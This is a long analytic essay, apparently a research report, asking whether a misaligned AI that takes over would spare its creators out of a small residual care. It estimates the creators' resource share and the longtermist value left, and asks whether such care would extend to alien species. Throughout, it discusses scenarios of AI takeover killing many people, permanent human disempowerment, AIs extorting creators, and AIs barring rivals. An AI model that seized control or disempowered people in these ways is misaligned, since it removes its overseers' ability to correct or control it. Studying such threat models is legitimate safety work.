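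Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail because of impatience, mistakes of this kind or an industrial race between AIs. He gave an 85% chance that such a motive exists, so the chance that it exists and is enough is about 70%. A much stronger motive would probably overcome most of the obstacles.

A small motive to spare people protects them mainly from the AI's industry. It protects them much less from a takeover in which killing is useful, because sparing people would then risk the AI's hold on power rather than use a small share of its resources. Greenblatt guessed that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, assuming that industry had not already driven humanity extinct. He also gave an 8% chance that AIs would actively want to kill many people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them. Overall, he estimated that a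 misaligned takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He described the notes as low-effort and very speculative, so these figures are best read as one informed researcher's guesses.

### Survival with an almost empty share

A patient AI that acts on its care will accept a month's delay if w is above roughly 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. In the saturating case, an AI just above that level spares its creators and gives them about 21 solar systems. An AI with w = 10⁻⁶ would wait up to 5,000 years, but it gives them only 32 solar systems (own arithmetic).

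Nearly all of what the AI gives up in the second example benefits nobody. A quarter of a galaxy becomes unreachable during the month's delay, about 50 million times as much as the creators receive. Counting that loss in s would greatly exaggerate what the creators own, so it makes more sense to count only the resources that the AI uses for them or places under their control.

If we learned that a distant AI had spared its creators out of care, we could infer that it cared enough to accept a small delay, but not that its creators had a share of resources anywhere near w. They might be safe, and richer than they had ever imagined, with less than a billionth of a billionth of what their AI controls.

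## How much longtermist value does the share preserve?

The AI with a care weight of a millionth left its creators about 32 solar systems and kept the rest of the reachable universe. How good that future is overall depends on what each of them does with its part. We can write this as

V = s·e + (1 − s)·a

where s is the creators' resource share, e is the value of each unit of resources in that share, and a is the value of each unit the AI spends on its own goals. We measure e and a against the best possible use of the same resources, which counts as 1. V is then the fraction of the future's potential value that survives the takeover. The formula (own derivation) treats value as linear in resources, as longtermists usually do.

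An AI with no care for its creators would produce a future worth a, so care adds s(e − a). If the AI's own spending does no harm, this is at most s. A trillionth share therefore adds at most a trillionth of the value that was possible, however wisely the creators use it.

### A trillionth of the stars

Even a trillionth would give the creators between one billion and 100 billion stars, based on Ord's count of 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, a trillionth of which is two billion. If the AI's probes could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, the creators' trillionth would be between one million and 100 million stars (own arithmetic).

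A trillionth of the starlight equals the light of only about 100 million Suns, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun. That is still about 3 × 10²¹ times humanity's present power use (own arithmetic), which Ord puts at about 12 trillion watts, so the creators would have lost only what they might have had later.

### Near-total loss or near-total rescue

Whether that loss matters depends on how value grows with resources. The table compares four ways of scoring the same outcomes if the creators use their share perfectly (e = 1).

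In one linear column the AI's own spending is worth nothing, and in the other it is worth 1% of the ideal. The next column treats every tenfold increase in resources as equally good. It starts at zero for humanity's present 12 trillion watts and reaches 100% when the creators have all the starlight, about 33.5 tenfold increases above that. The last column is for the person-centred view, on which what matters is that the creators alive at the takeover live long and well. It uses the saturating formula from the previous section, with one solar system as the scale.

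| Share s | Number of stars | Linear, a = 0 | Linear, a = 1% | Every tenfold increase counts equally | Person-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 100 to 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁷% | 1% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰% | 1% | 64% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% | 1.0001% | 82% | 100% |
| 10⁻² | 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | 1% | 1.99% | 94% | 100% |

(Own arithmetic, from Ord's figures. Some entries are rounded.)

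Nearly everyone who could have lived a good life would have lived in the galaxies that the AI turned into crystal, and on the linear view their absence is almost all of the loss. On the person-centred view, people who never exist have lost nothing, and everyone who does exist has more than they can use.

The two views can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one way of developing AI gives a 50% chance of an aligned successor and a 50% chance of an AI that kills its creators. Another way gives only a 49% chance of an aligned successor, but the misaligned AI would leave its creators a trillionth. A linear longtermist picks the first, because a trillionth can't make up for a one-point lower chance of alignment. Someone with the person-centred view picks the second, because it raises the chance of a good outcome, on that view, from 50% to 100%.

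Most people probably hold some mixture of these views. In the debate over Christiano's 2023 comments, one participant worried that readers would take him to mean a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia. That might not sound so bad to someone who expects to die of old age if AI is delayed. Christiano answered that losing control of the future with a 50% risk of death is about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% risk. The ratio would be 56% for someone who cared only about survival and close to 100% for a strict linear longtermist. A ratio of 70% implies that losing control of the future is about as alarming as a 43% risk of dying (own arithmetic).

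Someone unsure which moral view is right has a reason to welcome a small share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) recommends deliberately giving a small fraction of cosmic resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy, because this achieves a near-best future by their standards and leaves almost all the resources for other views. An AI that keeps a little care for its creators might do this unintentionally.

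The person-centred column assumes that the crystal is harmless. Forethought points out that a moral view can limit how much good things count without limiting how much bad things count. On such a view, the creators' safety would be good, but a little suffering in each of 20 billion galaxies could still make the whole future bad.

### What would the creators do with their share?

If the AI manages the share itself, e could be close to zero. The bodies of eight billion people need only about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output (own arithmetic). An AI that reserved a whole solar system for them and did nothing else with it would leave almost all of that energy unused. By the linear standard, the share would be nearly worthless, though the people living there might be satisfied. An AI that used the remaining energy for crystal would waste less, but s would be smaller.

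If the creators control the share, e depends mostly on how much of it they use impartially. Even 32 solar systems would give each of eight billion people about eight times the sunlight that reaches the whole Earth (own arithmetic). They would quickly run out of ordinary things to buy. Forethought considers whether people this rich would become altruists. Self-interested wants usually have steeply diminishing returns, while the wish to do good usually fades more slowly, so people with even a weak wish to do good could end up spending most of a vast fortune on it.

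But some selfish wants don't fade either. A person might want a thousand blissful copies of themselves, or more shrines than a rival has. The amount that today's rich give away is not very encouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion a year their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

Greenblatt is more hopeful. He expects that under human control, more than half of the resources in other galaxies would go to whatever people concluded after careful reflection with an altruistic bent, because he thinks people who don't reflect in this way probably don't care much about using distant galaxies. This reason seems weaker for a small share. If the creators have a trillionth, each gets roughly between a tenth of a star and a dozen stars (own arithmetic), and people who don't care about distant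 galaxies might well want to keep a star.

Some selfish spending is valuable from an impartial point of view. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. They would count all the happiness of a person who uses a star to live happily for a billion years, but they would value the shrines much less.

How much longtermist value the share preserves also depends on the creators' institutions. If each person controls a part of the share, a small group of altruists can use its part as it likes. If the creators decide everything by majority vote, the majority might ban things that the altruists value highly but the majority doesn't care about. And if a few people control the whole share, there may be no altruists among them.

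How high could e be? William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Convergence and Compromise*, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments in that essay led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, then revise it to between 5% and 10%. He thinks a very good future is a narrow target that even well-meaning people could miss. They might agree that happiness is all that matters and still disagree about which experiences are happiest, or which kinds of mind should have them.

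Greenblatt guesses that control by humans in general would lose only about a third of the value he would expect if he were in control himself. His standard is less demanding than MacAskill's, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But if we take 5% to two-thirds as a rough range for e, V varies by less than one part in a million across that range when the creators have a millionth of the resources. The AI's use of the remaining resources could matter far more.

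### What is the AI's own spending worth?

In 2024, AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman asked whether a world made by a misaligned AI "rounds to zero" when judged by people's own values or still has substantial positive value. He thought that he and others in his field had not considered this question enough.

Besides the figure of a third, Greenblatt also gave one for AI control. He was less keen on what AIs would want, and put the value at "more like 1⁄9". He left trade with other civilizations out of both figures and said he was incredibly unconfident in them. The most natural reading is that e is about two-thirds and a is about a ninth. If the creators kept a millionth of the universe, V would then rise from 0.1111111 to 0.1111117. They would need a seventh of the universe for their part to be worth as much as the AI's (own arithmetic).

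The value of a may be much lower than a ninth. But even if a is only 1%, a perfectly used millionth share raises V only from 1% to 1.0001%. Raising a from 1% to 1.01% would increase V a hundred times as much. A millionth share contributes most of V only if a is below about a millionth.

If a is above about one part in 50 million, sparing the creators could slightly reduce longtermist value, because the month's delay puts about 50 million times as much out of reach as the creators receive. Hardly anyone would regard this as a reason to kill them, but it shows how small the gift is on the linear view.

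An AI that wants crystal might still produce something of value if its goals overlap with ours. Someone who replied to Neyman described an AI that doesn't care about humans but does care about creating happy minds and giving them plenty of resources, and called this outcome slightly disappointing but acceptable. In our terms, this AI has no residual care and a high a. On the linear view, its future is worth far more than the future of an AI that makes crystal and gives its creators a millionth. The same person expected most misaligned AIs to create few happy minds, and perhaps few minds of any kind.

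An AI might also produce good things as a means to something else. Forethought lists some that almost any ambitious agent would produce, including knowledge, complex systems and feats of engineering. If any of these is good in itself, a is above zero. But an AI that values knowledge only as a way to make crystal would stop acquiring it once it knew enough about crystal, so it would end up with less knowledge than an AI that values knowledge for its own sake.

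Finally, AIs might come to agree with us about ethics by thinking hard. Forethought doubts this even for humans. If there are moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Both points seem stronger for a misaligned AI, whose values start further from ours. So I expect a to be well below e, though perhaps not a million times smaller.

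The value could also be negative. One person replied to Greenblatt that a misaligned AI controlling the universe probably had negative expected value, partly because they gave some weight to suffering-focused ethics, which prioritizes preventing suffering. Greenblatt guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computation might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. He still expected most misaligned AIs to produce roughly nothing of value, with some chance of producing something good. Any suffering they caused as a side effect would probably be much less intense than suffering they caused on purpose.

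With Greenblatt's factor of five, an AI that spent one part in five million of its resources on the worst possible things would cancel out the good from a perfectly used millionth (own arithmetic). The participant who worried about Christiano's message had similarly asked why, if training can leave an AI with a trillionth part of kindness, it couldn't also leave a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano thought spite was much less likely, because an AI gains little from it during training. If he is right, the larger danger to V is suffering that the AI is indifferent to, such as the suffering of minds it puts to work.

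### Permanent disempowerment

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean that humanity survives, but AIs take almost all of the cosmic endowment and humanity never gets it back. People can still live as well as their small share of resources allows. Nesov thinks this outcome is likely if companies go on developing AI as they do now. It could happen without a violent takeover, if people hand over more and more control.

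Nesov expects life to be good in the small share of the universe left to humans. Humans treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, but a superintelligence would need nothing from humans and so would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions. Running the humans' share well would take only a fraction of the resources already set aside for them. The AIs would still need some slight concern for humans. Nesov compares this to how most people would feel about a civilization of intelligent octopuses: they would not want it to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

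One reader thought that permanent disempowerment depended on a very fragile balance, because humans would die out if the AIs cared slightly less and would get a real share of power if they cared slightly more. The worry is fair if the AIs' care grows in proportion to resources. It is much weaker in the saturating case from the previous section, where every care weight from about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.9 gave the creators between 21 and 48 solar systems. If care usually saturates, an enormous range of possible AIs would leave humans permanently disempowered.

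Nesov stresses that limited resources are a loss even for people who live well. Individual humans could not grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because only so much matter fits around one star, and signals between the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years. After the stars burn out, a small stock of resources would also limit how long people and their civilization could last.

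This could also lower e. Eight billion people with 32 solar systems have far more than they need for a few thousand years. If they hope to live for trillions of years, they have a selfish use for every star and less reason to devote any to strangers.

Nesov also considers an AI so stingy that it lets everyone die, keeps their genetic data and records, and recreates humanity when that is more convenient. On the linear view, it hardly matters whether the people who receive the small share are the original ones. On the person-centred view, the AI has killed everyone who mattered, and the new humans don't make up for it. On that view, the survival of the species could therefore be a rescue or a total loss, depending on whether the original people survive.

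Nesov argues for waiting because the loss is so large. Humanity could get its small share from AIs within ten years, or spend perhaps a thousand years learning to build AIs safely and keep much more. A thousand-year delay would make only about one part in five million of the reachable universe unreachable (calculated from Ord's rate). For a linear longtermist, the wait is worth it if it makes an aligned successor even slightly more likely and other dangers don't grow in the meantime. Nesov thinks a world able to pause AI for that long could probably also control the other dangers, since humans cause almost all of them.

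His opponents mostly want to help people who are alive now, who would not survive a thousand-year wait. For someone who holds the person-centred view, getting a small share of the universe within ten years could be much better than their distant descendants getting all of it.

### Could the creators buy better behaviour?

Permanently disempowered creators can't get the galaxies back, but they might still influence what happens in them by trading with their AI. Forethought is fairly optimistic about trade between people with different moral views. In one of its examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, and a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the small group. Both would get nearly everything they want, because the majority doesn't care much about distant galaxies.

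The crystal-making AI does care about distant galaxies, so its creators can't expect such a bargain. They would have to look for changes that matter a great deal to them but hardly interfere with the AI's goals.

Suppose 1% of the AI's resources go to running worker minds that are neither happy nor unhappy. Making them happy would reduce each one's work by one part in 100 million, and so the AI's total output by one part in 10 billion. If running a happy worker is a tenth as good as the best use of the same resources, a rises by 0.1 percentage points. Creators with a millionth of the universe could make up the AI's loss 10,000 times over, and the change would do about a thousand times as much good as they could do by using their whole share directly. Creators with a trillionth could make up only a hundredth of the loss (own arithmetic, on invented numbers).

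Nobody knows whether improvements that take so few resources exist. Greenblatt expects the welfare of minds used for labour to be only a tiny part of all the good and bad in the future. A bigger gain would come from making something that satisfies both sides, such as a crystal for the AI that could also serve as hardware for happy minds. Forethought thinks this is unlikely when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. The best crystal for the AI would probably make a poor computer, and each side would do about as well by keeping its own resources.

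Using the share to bargain with the AI has a more basic problem. The AI gave its creators 32 solar systems because it preferred this to giving them 31. If they offer to return one, they are offering something the AI would rather they kept, so it has no reason to give them anything in exchange.

The creators can still ask the AI for things. If it thinks they already have nearly everything they need, it will give up at most about one more solar system's worth of crystal to satisfy them completely. But if it counts respecting their wishes about the rest of the universe as part of their good, an AI with w = 10⁻⁶ might give up as much as a millionth of its output to honor them (own arithmetic, from the saturating case). It could then make its workers happy without getting anything in return. So what the AI counts as the creators' good may affect V more than the size of the share does.

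Payment makes more sense if the share belongs to the creators. The AI may have promised it to them before taking over and be unable or unwilling to break the promise. It would then gain by getting a star back. Forethought expects such deals to be much easier than today, because superintelligent advisers could search at length for good bargains and write contracts that nobody could break.

The creators would do best if they were patient and the AI was not. An AI that values crystal made next year 1% less than crystal made now would value a star used 10,000 years from now at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a star used today (own arithmetic). Its creators could give up a few stars for a century and get most of the universe after that in return. But such an AI would wait less than an hour to save them if its care weight were a millionth, so creators who survive to trade with their AI probably have a patient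 one.

Bargaining also exposes the creators to threats. An agent that doesn't care about suffering in distant galaxies can extort someone who does by threatening to create suffering minds unless they hand over their stars. Forethought warns that such threats could wipe out much of the value of a future built on trade, even if agents carried out only a few of them. Even if no threat is carried out, people with good values may lose resources because they give in more often and are less willing to make threats themselves. An AI that cares about its creators has some reason not to extort them. But if several AIs share the universe, the others may have no such reason, and the creators would need their own AI to protect them.

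## Would the care extend to alien species met later?

An AI that spreads through billions of galaxies may find some of them already inhabited. If it cares only about its creators, it has no reason of its own to spare a species like the iron smelters in the path of the crystal-making AI.

The AI might still leave the smelters alone for its creators' sake, if it counts respect for the creators' wishes as part of their good and they would be horrified to learn that it had killed the smelters. This protection depends on the creators' character, since a species loyal only to its own nest would not ask for it.

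General kindness covers the smelters directly, but the creators then have to share it. They lose much less by sharing if the AI's care for each species saturates than if the AI divides a fixed sum among all the species. If the AI splits a total care weight of a millionth evenly among a million species, each has a weight of a trillionth. The saturating formula then gives each species about 18 solar systems, compared with 32 for creators who have the AI's kindness to themselves (own arithmetic).

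If the AI's values merely overlap with its creators' values, it might want happy minds like theirs. It would then see some good in happy smelters, and more good the more they resemble the creators, but it could use the smelters' sun to run vastly more minds of exactly the type it wants. Resemblance therefore doesn't save the smelters unless they are already close to the best possible use of their matter. One participant in the 2023 debate similarly liked chickens and wished them well, but did not think that adding chickens could improve a perfect world. Christiano meant a different kind of kindness, saying that humans care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and not just about having cow-shaped objects around.

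### Putting humans in the AI's place

Christiano tested this kind of care by imagining humans about to meet a weaker species that they have no reason to kill. The creatures are very alien, but they can communicate clearly, and their preferences are about as coherent as ours. Before the humans arrive, one creature says that the humans gain nothing from killing them and seem to care a tiny bit, so perhaps they will let the creatures do as they like with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about how the creatures should live, and to impose a change about as bad as murder.

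Christiano sided with the first creature. He thought ordinary respect for the creatures' autonomy would be enough to stop humans from killing them, even without a complete theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection.

The creatures in this example can communicate, so the humans can find out whether their help is welcome. The creatures also have coherent preferences, which give the humans something definite to respect. And the humans have no reason to kill them, so the example leaves out any species that might become dangerous. It is therefore good evidence about the smelters at most, and weaker evidence about whales or a rival superintelligence.

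Soares doubted that the meeting would go well even under these conditions, because giving the aliens what they wished for could ruin them. He noted that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant answered that anyone worried about this could leave the aliens alone.

That answer seems right about survival, and more so for the smelters than for the AI's creators. The AI begins its industry on its creators' planet, so to spare them it must either slow down or move them. It can leave the smelters alone by building around the next star.

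A different objection is that kindness towards existing creatures might not survive reflection. One participant expected to end up giving minds alive in 2022 no special consideration over possible minds that seemed more deserving. If a stronger species thinks this way, it won't accept that being there first gives the smelters a claim to their planet. Christiano did not believe that humans would reach this conclusion, but an AI might have millions of years to think before it meets its first aliens.

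In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, a reader calculated that the matter needed to keep one human alive for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. Someone replied by asking what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet and did not want to become computers, and whether humans would do anything to them as bad as killing them.

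One person thought humans would probably upload any aliens they met, whether the aliens liked it or not, because the planet could then support far more minds, and would probably forbid them to build a superintelligence. Another imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality required them to build a machine that would turn them all into paperclips, including their children. These beings would object strongly to any interference, even if offered a great many paperclips somewhere else. This person predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention.

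These are a few readers' guesses about what humans would do, so they are weak evidence. But humans are the only species whose kindness we can observe, and the readers were unsure whether humans would let aliens live as they wished. We should be at least as unsure about a misaligned AI with a millionth part of kindness.

### Wanting a pattern everywhere

Greenblatt distinguished motives that concern only the final arrangement of matter from motives that also concern what one does to others. An AI with only the first kind has no reason to favour whoever is already using some matter. It would kill aliens to replace them with something it liked slightly better, even if sparing them took a tiny fraction of its resources. He thought humans often have motives of the second kind and would probably leave aliens alone when doing so took so few resources.

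The writer Joe Carlsmith develops this contrast in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He points out that a total utilitarian who had enough power and followed the theory strictly would replace everyone, as would an AI that wants paperclips, because living bodies are an inefficient way to make either pleasure or paperclips. The same is true if the goal is a more attractive pattern, such as "fun". So an aligned successor could also clear away the smelters, if its makers wanted one ideal pattern everywhere and nothing else.

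Carlsmith proposes an alternative he calls niceness, which gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. He discusses a scenario that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which extremely slow aliens run a computer that Fridman is trapped in. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not just slaughter the aliens to escape. Carlsmith adds a version in which the aliens are peaceful, do not suffer and use all their resources to make paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, perhaps by moving to another planet, even though he would much rather they made something more fun.

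In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans use force against a species that eats its own conscious, suffering children. Carlsmith thinks a nice agent can be justified in crossing a boundary to prevent such harm. But an AI that accepted this principle might have a different idea of harm. If it thought the smelters' way of raising children was cruel, it might end their way of life while trying to be nice.

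Carlsmith also separates the fear that misaligned AI will kill people and take what they have from the fear that its values will decide what happens to the rest of the universe. To consider the second fear by itself, he imagines law-abiding humans who love paperclips. They become the most powerful group by honest work and turn most of the galaxies into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure home. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to one country beating another to uninhabited land, not to an invasion, because distant galaxies don't belong to us in any meaningful sense.

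By this standard, an AI could take almost all of the smelters' galaxy without wronging them, as long as it left them what was already theirs. It is unclear how much that includes. The smelters live on one planet and depend on its sun, but they have never visited the outer planets or the comets. Carlsmith admits that even on Earth it is hard to say when something becomes someone's, as with the territory of wild animals.

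A misaligned successor has already seized effectively all power from its makers, so it is unlikely to respect boundaries strongly. It could still have a faint reluctance to kill, which may be enough to spare the smelters.

### Microbes, smelters and rivals

The AI may meet life without intelligence, a civilization that has not yet built a powerful AI, or another expanding civilization. The first is probably much more common than the second. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and humans have existed for about 300,000 of them. A visitor arriving at a random time in the habitable period would have about a one in 18,000 chance of coming during those 300,000 years (own arithmetic).

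An AI's respect for the preferences of weak agents would not protect microbes, which have no preferences. It might protect animals, though the AI could not ask them what they want. To spare a world of microbes, the AI would have to value life itself or care about species that might evolve there.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. In the model, they also prevent new civilizations from arising there. An AI that expanded this way could therefore spare every intelligent creature it met and still prevent many species from coming into existence.

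Meetings with living pre-AI civilizations could be rare. In the simulated universe that makes our observations most likely, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe. Only 2.5% of technological civilizations ever become grabby, so there are 39 others for each one that expands. If each of these lasts a million years, and the AI's probes arrive at a random time during the eight billion years in which nearly all grabby civilizations appear, there would be about one meeting for every 200 expanding successors. If the others lasted 100 million years, there would be about one meeting for every two successors. Both rates are this report's own arithmetic, based on a rough model.

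A different simulation has only about 150 grabby civilizations in the same volume, and about 90% of technological civilizations become grabby. One civilization stays put for every nine that expand, so meetings with weaker species would be rarer still (own arithmetic). Many AIs might have a general kindness but rarely meet a species like the smelters to protect.

Kindness matters much less when the AI meets an expanding rival. The rival can defend itself, retaliate or offer a bargain, so even an AI with no kindness has reasons to avoid a war. How strong those reasons are would depend largely on whether attack or defence is easier across cosmic distances. For example, if a defender could destroy its own resources before losing them, an attacker would have little to gain. Finnveden thinks developers might be able to make AIs more inclined to seek bargains that benefit both sides, including with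 aliens they physically meet. This could help even if the AI turns out to be misaligned.

### A solar system or a galaxy?

Suppose the AI does find the smelters in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and could reach 20 billion such galaxies in total. The table compares what it would lose by being more or less generous.

| What the AI gives up | Share of what it could reach | Equivalent number of stars |
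|---|---|---|
| The smelters' solar system | 5 × 10⁻²² | 1 |
| One solar system in every galaxy | 10⁻¹¹ | 20 billion |
| A month's delay at the start, to spare its creators | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 30 billion |
| The smelters' whole galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100 billion |
| The region of an average expanding civilization | 0.025 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

(Own arithmetic. The last row assumes 40 expanding civilizations in the reachable universe, a figure from Cook's model.)

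Sparing the smelters takes about 30 billion times fewer resources than sparing the creators, because by the time the AI reaches the smelters, it can use other stars instead of waiting. Even if every reachable galaxy had one civilization like theirs, sparing all of their solar systems would take fewer resources than the AI loses by delaying a month to spare its creators.

We can't infer from an AI's treatment of its creators how it will treat aliens, or the other way round. An AI with general kindness and a care weight of 10⁻¹⁵ for each species would let its creators die rather than accept a month's delay, yet it would spare every weaker civilization it met for the rest of time. An AI that cared only about its creators would spare them, but the weaker civilizations it met would die.

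The AI's kindness also has to last much longer to help aliens than to help its creators. The creators need it during the first months or years, but most reachable galaxies are billions of light-years away, so reflection or redesign has far more time to remove it.

Sparing worlds that have life but no intelligent species could take far more resources, because there may be so many of them. If one star in a thousand has a living planet, sparing them all would use a thousandth of the AI's resources. An AI that set aside a trillionth for this could spare only one such world in a billion (own arithmetic).

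The AI would also have to make sure that the smelters never became a threat. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that leaving humans one star wouldn't matter much to an AI, provided humans couldn't interfere with its other plans. The AI would probably impose the same condition on the smelters. They could keep their planet and sun, but they would be permanently disempowered, unable to build a powerful AI of their own or settle other stars without permission.

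An AI would give up three times as much by leaving an alien species its whole galaxy as it would by the month's delay. So an AI that cares enough about its creators to wait three months for them might leave the aliens their galaxy, if it cared about both equally and thought the aliens needed that much. If it thought one solar system was enough for them, it would keep the rest. It would need a care weight of at least about 2.5% to leave them a region as large as an average expanding civilization's, far above the faint kindness Christiano had in mind.

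### How much space would others have settled?

For longtermist value, the large regions matter much more than the spared solar systems. Some of the space that an AI takes would otherwise have stayed empty, and some would have gone to others. Finnveden estimates that other civilizations would eventually reach about two-thirds of the space that a civilization from Earth would reach first.

If humans died out from a cause other than AI, intelligent life might evolve on Earth again, so the share of space left empty could be smaller still. If the chance of that is two-thirds, Finnveden's estimate of the empty share falls to about 10%. A misaligned AI that killed humanity and expanded would occupy the space itself.

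Finnveden's estimate of one-third comes from a simulation in which civilizations spread at 80% of the speed of light. On average, a civilization from Earth would get first to only about 5% of the universe it could reach. Other civilizations would already have taken the rest, and most of them would be too far away for us to see yet.

We have never observed another civilization, so these estimates depend heavily on what we infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. This makes universes with more observers like us more likely, and so favours those where intelligent life is common. But if it were too common, someone would have reached us by now. Together, these considerations favour a universe with many civilizations, nearly all of them not yet visible to us. Under this assumption,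 the Center on Long-Term Risk model makes it almost certain that we would meet others.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some group, such as members of technological civilizations, so a larger number of civilizations doesn't make our existence more likely. With this assumption, Cook's model gives about an 85% chance that no expanding civilization exists in the region we could affect.

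That result depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can, most civilizations should appear there in the far future, and our early appearance around a star like the Sun would be odd. Expanding civilizations would explain it, because they would fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. So if we were certain that these planets could support advanced life, even the self-sampling assumption would favour the view that others are on their way.

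Some people avoid choosing between the assumptions by asking which universe they should act as if they lived in. Any exact copies of you will make the same choice as you, so your choice matters more in universes with more copies. Cook finds that total utilitarians who reason this way should act as if there were about 40 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the one we can affect. Later calculations based on the two models suggest that, if our descendants never set out, others would take about 64% of the space our descendants would have settled on Finnveden's model, and about 84% on Cook's. Ignoring the copies lowers these figures to at most about 1% on Finnveden's model and 50% on Cook's.

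Researchers disagree about which of these figures to use. MacAskill has said that one could reasonably put a 90% probability on aliens settling the solar systems that we would otherwise settle. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he considered the alternative quite plausible. A range from almost zero to more than four-fifths seems fair.

An AI that cares about existing weak agents in general would expand almost as far as an indifferent one, leaving out only a few inhabited solar systems. Some of the civilizations that would otherwise have settled this space are expanding rivals, which are not weak, and others have not evolved yet, so the AI would have no reason to save room for them.

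## What mix of values results across many civilizations?

If other civilizations settle much of the universe, its long-run future depends on how it is divided between aligned and misaligned successors.

### Adding up the shares

Let p be the share of all settled resources that aligned successors hold. Misaligned successors hold the other 1 − p. Suppose that a fraction q of them, weighted by resources, have residual care, and that each of these spends a share s on its creators. Evolved species' values then direct a share

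E = p + (1 − p)·q·s

of everything (own derivation). The first term comes from successful alignment and the second from care. The two are equal when

q·s = p / (1 − p)

When p is small, the right-hand side is close to p, so care noticeably changes E only if the share of resources that misaligned AIs give away is comparable to the share that aligned successors hold.

The table sets q at 0.8, near the top of the range of guesses about how common care is.

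| Aligned successors' share p | Creators' share s | Contribution of care, (1 − p)·q·s | Total E | Part of E that comes from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.00004% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.10000072 | 0.0007% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 44% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | under a billionth of 1% |

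(Own arithmetic.)

If aligned successors hold a tenth of the universe and caring AIs give away a millionth, care adds a negligible amount to what creators get. If aligned successors hold only a millionth and caring AIs give away a thousandth, creators get about 800 times as much from care as from alignment. The last row uses the 32 solar systems that creators received when the AI's care saturated. At that share, care would match alignment only if there were about 4 × 10¹⁸ misaligned successors for every aligned one of the same size.

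Care supplies almost everything only in the odd case where nearly every attempt at alignment fails, yet most of the resulting AIs give their creators a thousandth of all they have. If Soares is right that even a little care is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment, q·s would also be tiny wherever p is. Christiano's view allows q·s to be much larger than p. But a thousandth is a billion times the trillionth he was arguing about, and an AI whose care is fully satisfied by giving a few solar systems would never give that much.

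p could also be tiny because aligned successors are common but unambitious. Suppose half of all species succeed at alignment and are content with a thousand galaxies each, while each misaligned AI takes a billion. Aligned successors then hold about a millionth of everything, even though alignment succeeds half the time (own arithmetic). By those species' own standards, little has gone wrong.

Uncertainty about p makes care matter less. Even a 1% chance that p is 0.1 adds 0.001 to the expected value of E, more than the 0.0008 that care adds in the table's best case. Care makes up most of the expected total only for someone nearly certain that aligned successors hold almost nothing.

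### How much do aligned successors hold?

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Soares made a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the rest all build aligned successors, and every successor, aligned or not, holds an equally large region, p is two-thirds.

Soares admitted that he did not have much of an argument, only a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". Still, he thought a species could be better equipped than humans in several separate ways. It might be smarter, think more coherently or coordinate better by the time it reached our level of technology. A hive mind, for instance, would not need to rush. He was inclined to put the failure rate even lower, but the one evolved species we have seen appeared determined to destroy itself.

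He also considered what would happen if humans somehow never built superintelligence. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would take over our part of the universe, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep it. These figures are closer to p than a count of species is, because they concern who ends up with the resources. Evolved aliens take over in five-eighths of the cases in which either they or an alien-built AI does (own arithmetic).

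One reader thought that Soares's own premises supported the opposite conclusion. In many alternative histories of the last century, the reader argued, nuclear war or a similar disaster leaves humanity dead or in barbarism. Most species that survive such dangers would then lose control to their AIs, so we should expect to meet the AIs rather than their makers.

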